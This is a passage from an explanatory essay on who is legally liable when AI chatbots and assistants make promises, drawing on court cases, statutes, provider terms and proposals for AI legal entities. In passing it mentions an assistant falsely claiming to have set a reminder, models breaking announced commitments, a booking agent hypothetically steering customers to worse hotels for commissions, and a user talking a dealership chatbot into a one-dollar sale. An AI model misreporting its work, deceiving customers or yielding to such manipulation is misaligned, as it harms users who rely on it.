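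CTILS's *Chinese AI Service Provider Found Not Liable for Generating AI “Hallucinations”* (2026) explains why the court rejected the claim in December 2025. An AI system isn't a legal person, so it can't bind itself. It also wasn't the provider's agent or messenger, and no evidence showed that the provider had used it to communicate a decision to pay compensation. Liang couldn't reasonably rely on the promise because such systems are unpredictable, and the provider had displayed clear warnings about errors. Neither side appealed.

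The German and Chinese courts disagree about how far people may trust a chatbot, but the facts of the two cases differ enough to explain much of the disagreement. The German clinic installed its chatbot to answer questions about the clinic, and the visitor asked an obvious one. In the Chinese case, Liang was arguing with a general-purpose system that offered an absurd sum. The Hamm court expressly left open what would happen if a user had provoked a false answer with leading questions. A promise to cancel a subscription falls between these cases because it is an ordinary offer for an assistant to make, but it comes from a general-purpose product whose maker warns about mistakes.

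### How a program's words can bind a business

An employer may have to honour a discount that an employee promised without permission if the employer led the customer to believe the employee had permission. Lawyers call this apparent authority. *The Bot Gave Away the Store* applies the same test to customer-service chatbots. Whether the business must honour a chatbot's promise depends on what the business led customers to think the chatbot was allowed to do, and the chatbot's internal instructions don't settle the matter.

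Strictly speaking, only a person can be an agent in law. McDermott's *Can Chatbot Interactions Lead To Enforceable Contracts* (2024) addresses this by comparing a chatbot to a dog that fetches beer for its owner. The owner has to pay even for trips they didn't authorise, because the dog is an instrument through which the owner makes contracts. A company can likewise make contracts through a chatbot if customers reasonably understand that the company has authorised it to make deals. A 10% discount offered by a chatbot on an airline's support page would probably be enforceable, but probably not the one-dollar sale of a Chevrolet Tahoe that a user persuaded a car dealership's chatbot to agree to in 2023.

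US statutes also remove the objection that no human took part in making a contract. Proskauer's *Contract Law in the Age of Agentic AI* notes that every state except New York has adopted the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act (UETA). Minnesota's version, in *325L.14 Automated Transactions*, provides that a person and an "electronic agent" can form a contract, and that two electronic agents can do so even if nobody reviewed the terms. The federal E-SIGN Act, which Justia reproduces, prevents courts from rejecting a contract solely because an electronic agent helped to make it, as long as the agent's action is "legally attributable to the person to be bound".

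These statutes establish that software can be involved in making a contract, but they leave ordinary law to determine what the parties agreed and to whom the software's actions are attributed. A contract in the United States also generally requires each side to give something in return, and it may be hard to show that a user did so when a free assistant offers a favour.

Under a rule called promissory estoppel, a promise that isn't a contract may still be enforceable if someone relied on it and was harmed as a result. In *Smith v. Substack*, Smith wanted the publishing platform Substack to deal with unflattering posts, and asked its support chatbot whether the company answered complaints. The chatbot replied, "Yes, we respond to all complaints." Substack never responded, and Smith sued. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Can You Sue Over Assurances Made by Company's Customer Service AI Chatbot?* (2024)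 reproduces the federal judge's opinion dismissing the claim. The chatbot hadn't said how or when the company would respond, so in theory Substack could still keep the promise. Smith's losses, mainly some wasted time and a phone call to the police, were also too slight to support the claim.

A promise to cancel a named trial before noon on Friday is much more definite, because anyone can check at noon whether the assistant kept it. The user can also point to something they gave up, since they would otherwise have cancelled the trial themselves. "I'll keep an eye on your subscriptions" would probably fail in the same way as Substack's answer. A promise therefore has a better chance of holding up in court if it names the account, the action and the deadline.

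### When the assistant is the user's own

Unlike a business's chatbot, which speaks for the business, a personal assistant acts for its user, and the law tends to treat its dealings with outsiders as the user's own acts. The Future of Privacy Forum's *From Chatbot to Checkout* concludes that UETA applies to agents that buy things for people. If the assistant opens the streaming service's cancellation page on Friday and accepts an offer of a year at half price, the user has probably bought a year's subscription. Consumer Reports' *Empowering Consumers with Personal AI Agents* explains that under UETA, any kind of evidence can show whose act an electronic record was, and the user's login would be fairly strong evidence.

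In August 2026, an American appeal court took a similar view of who acts. Amazon had obtained an order barring Perplexity's AI agent from shopping on Amazon's site for customers. Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026) reports that the court lifted the order, holding that the user, not Perplexity, "accessed" Amazon's computers. *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon* (2026), on Eric Goldman's blog, reports the same result under a broader California statute, because that law also concerns the person who gains access or causes it.

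The case concerns anti-hacking law and an early stage of the dispute, so it doesn't settle who pays for an agent's mistakes. It should make it harder for a streaming service to use that law against an assistant sent by a user to cancel a trial subscription. But it fits a pattern that is awkward for users, who can be legally bound to other companies by what an assistant does, even though there may be nobody they can hold to the promises it makes them.

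Whether the provider owes the user anything depends first on its terms of service. The table covers OpenAI's and Anthropic's 2025 terms for American consumers. Both companies revise their terms, so a user with a complaint should check the version that applied on the day of the promise.

| | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Most the company would pay | $100 or the past 12 months' fees, whichever was more | $100 or the past six months' fees, whichever was more |
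| Where disputes went | Arbitration, unless the user opted out within 30 days, or a small-claims court | Courts in San Francisco |
| Changes to the service | Could discontinue it, with notice and a refund for unused time | Could remove features or stop offering it |

For someone who paid $20 a month, the limits were $240 and $120. Either would cover a $15 charge, so the cap matters only for larger losses, such as a badly booked $3,000 holiday. The harder problem is showing that the company owes anything. Both companies supplied their services "as is" and warned that the output could be wrong, and nothing in the terms made an assistant's statement a promise by the company.

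A general warning about errors is less convincing as a defence when the company sells the function that failed. For example, a warning is reasonable for a chatbot that may get a historical date wrong, but it is a much weaker excuse when a company advertises reminders and its assistant says it has set one but hasn't. European consumers are better placed because EU rules on digital services require a service to match its description and the seller's public statements. If it doesn't, a consumer can ask for a repair, a lower price or an end to the contract. An advertisement that an assistant can manage subscriptions is a public statement, but the assistant's own remark in a private chat probably isn't.

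### Small sums and missing evidence

Few people will go to court over $15. Moffatt's tribunal fees were C$125, though the airline had to repay them. Suppose a faulty update costs 100,000 users $15 each. Their total loss is $1.5 million, but if one in a thousand brings a claim and wins, the company pays only $1,500 plus costs. The company then has almost no financial reason to prevent the fault.

A class action, in which one lawsuit covers everybody affected, would change this calculation. OpenAI's 2025 terms ruled out class actions for users who hadn't opted out of arbitration, in which a private decision-maker, rather than a court, decides the dispute. Arbitration can be quick and cheap for one person, but it usually leaves no public ruling that the next user can cite.

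Users also have to prove what the assistant told them. In civil cases, this usually means showing that their account is more likely true than not. Moffatt did so with a screenshot, and an Air Canada employee had admitted by email that the chatbot's words were misleading. A user whose only evidence is a chat on the provider's servers has a weaker case, especially if the app has deleted the conversation or replaced it with a summary. Saving a copy when the assistant makes the promise takes a few seconds.

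A tribunal can also draw conclusions from a company's failure to produce evidence. Air Canada disputed Moffatt's figure for the bereavement fare but offered no evidence of its own, so the tribunal assumed that the airline's records wouldn't have helped it. A provider that logs its agent's actions but refuses to produce the log could face the same inference. This matters most for the promise about email, because the user can show that a message is missing but not what deleted it.

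### Regulators and consumer groups

Consumer protection law partly makes up for the lack of individual lawsuits, because an authority or an association can act on a practice that costs each person very little. The consumer association that sued the German clinic didn't have to show that anyone had booked a treatment because of the false answers. Nobody received compensation, but the clinic had to stop.

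Katie Hass, who directs Utah's Division of Consumer Protection, has a similar view of companies that blame their chatbots. In KSL's *What is a company's obligation when AI chatbot makes a promise*, she says that "'The chatbot did it' is not going to be an excuse" for deceptive practices, and compares it to the old excuse that a rogue salesperson went off script.

Regulators can also act against companies that make unsupported claims about their products. In 2024 the US Federal Trade Commission accused DoNotPay, which advertised "the world's first robot lawyer", of never having tested whether its service worked as well as a human lawyer. The company agreed to pay $193,000 and to stop making such claims without evidence. The same reasoning could apply to a company that advertises an assistant for reminders and subscriptions without measuring how often it completes those tasks. Experiments like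 the one by Tang and colleagues on empty commitments would be useful evidence in such a case, since one forgotten cancellation is weak evidence of how often the assistant fails.

### Europe's product and logging rules

The EU's revised Product Liability Directive covers products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. It treats software, including AI systems, as a product, whereas the Hangzhou court classed Liang's chatbot as a service. The maker of a defective product must pay for the harm the product causes, even if the maker wasn't careless, and can't exclude this liability in its terms. If a case is too technical for the injured person to prove, a court can presume that the product was defective.

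But the directive covers only death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to property, and the destruction or corruption of data that the person doesn't use for work. It doesn't cover purely financial loss, so the user has no claim under it if the assistant forgets the cancellation it promised on Monday. If the assistant breaks its other promise from Monday and permanently deletes private email, the user may have a claim, as long as a court agrees that software which deletes without permission is defective. The user would normally have nothing to claim for if they could restore the messages from the trash at no cost.

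The EU's AI Act requires systems it classes as high-risk, such as those that screen job applicants or assess people's credit, to record events automatically. Providers and the organisations that use these systems must generally keep the logs for at least six months. An assistant that tidies mailboxes and cancels trials isn't normally classed as high-risk, so these rules usually won't solve the problem of proof for its users.

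The duty does not yet apply even to high-risk systems. The Act originally set August 2026 as the starting date, but EU lawmakers have agreed to postpone it to December 2027 for most such systems and to August 2028 for those built into products like medical devices. Six months is also shorter than the year or more that a record of deletions should last. For now, Europeans can get further with data protection law, which lets them ask a company for a copy of the personal data it holds about them. That should normally include any of their conversations the company still has, along with any promises made in them.

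### Should an agent answer for itself?

All these rules depend on identifying a person or company behind the agent. Schneier on Security supports this approach, arguing that the law should treat an AI agent as the agent of whoever deploys it. This works well when one company trains, runs and sells an assistant, but it is harder to apply when a promise passes through several companies' agents and some of those agents no longer exist by the time anyone complains.

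Arbel and colleagues propose a new legal entity, the "algorithmic corporation" or A-corp, to connect an agent's actions to somebody who can pay. Humans would own it and AI systems would run it. It could own property, make contracts, sue and be sued. Each A-corp would have a digital certificate, and an action would count legally as the A-corp's only if it carried that certificate. The AI in charge could give other AIs narrower permissions, such as permission to book hotels but not to borrow money.

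An A-corp would benefit users because the party bound by a promise would stay the same. If a promise made on Monday carried an A-corp's certificate, the A-corp would still be bound by it on Friday, even if a different model was by then doing the work. The user wouldn't have to find out which copy of the model had made the promise. The scheme also needs a public register of owners, which would provide thin identity, the link from each action to a responsible human.

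They hope that A-corps would also provide thick identity, so that penalties could influence the AI systems themselves. An AI needs money and computing power to achieve almost any goal. The AIs controlling an A-corp would therefore have reason to guard its assets, to share control only with systems that have the same goals, and to avoid breaches that lead to damages. A-corps that chose badly would waste their resources and fail. The surviving A-corps would come to behave like single agents that respond to the threat of a lawsuit.

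That prediction depends on AI systems consistently protecting their assets over long periods. The experiments with repeated games give it only limited support, since some models kept breaking their announcements even with more rounds to play. The link to a human owner doesn't depend on this prediction, so it would be useful even if the rest of the theory were wrong.

Leibo and colleagues argue that legal personhood is a bundle of rights and duties that society can grant or impose separately. An AI agent could make contracts and pay damages without having the right to vote, and no one would have to decide whether it is conscious. Their strongest example is an agent that earns enough to pay for its own servers and keeps running after its owner dies. If it then harms someone, there is no company to sue, but a court could seize the agent's funds or order its software shut down.

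The main objection, made by Joanna Bryson, Mihailis Diamantis and Thomas Grant in *Of, for, and by the People* (2017), is that people would use artificial legal persons to escape liability for their own conduct. Suppose a travel company places its booking agent in an A-corp with $500 in the bank. The agent steers 100 customers to worse hotels, costing each $150, and the commissions go to the travel company. The customers' claims total $15,000, but the A-corp can pay only about three cents on the dollar.

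Companies can already do much the same with an underfunded subsidiary, but A-corps could make the practice cheaper and more common. Under the proposal, owners could still be responsible for harm that they could reasonably have prevented. That helps, but a user would have to show what the owner could have done, which is difficult when the fault lies somewhere inside a model. Moffatt had to show only that the airline had been careless about its own website, and the consumer association in Hamm didn't have to show carelessness at all.

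Recent legislation discourages treating an AI system as responsible separately from the people who develop or use it. DLA Piper's *The emerging common law of chatbots* (2026) describes a California law, AB 316, that prevents anyone who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing in a civil case that the system caused the harm autonomously. Defendants can still dispute whether the system caused the harm, whether they could have foreseen it and whether someone else was partly to blame.

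The objection is much weaker if an agent's liability is added to the company's instead of replacing it. The law could require an A-corp to hold insurance or a deposit in proportion to the business it does, much as a stake backs a single promise, and let users claim from the parent company for anything the A-corp couldn't pay. This would add little for users of a consumer assistant from a large provider, because they already know which company to blame. It would help much more when someone deals with an unfamiliar agent whose owner is abroad or can't be found.
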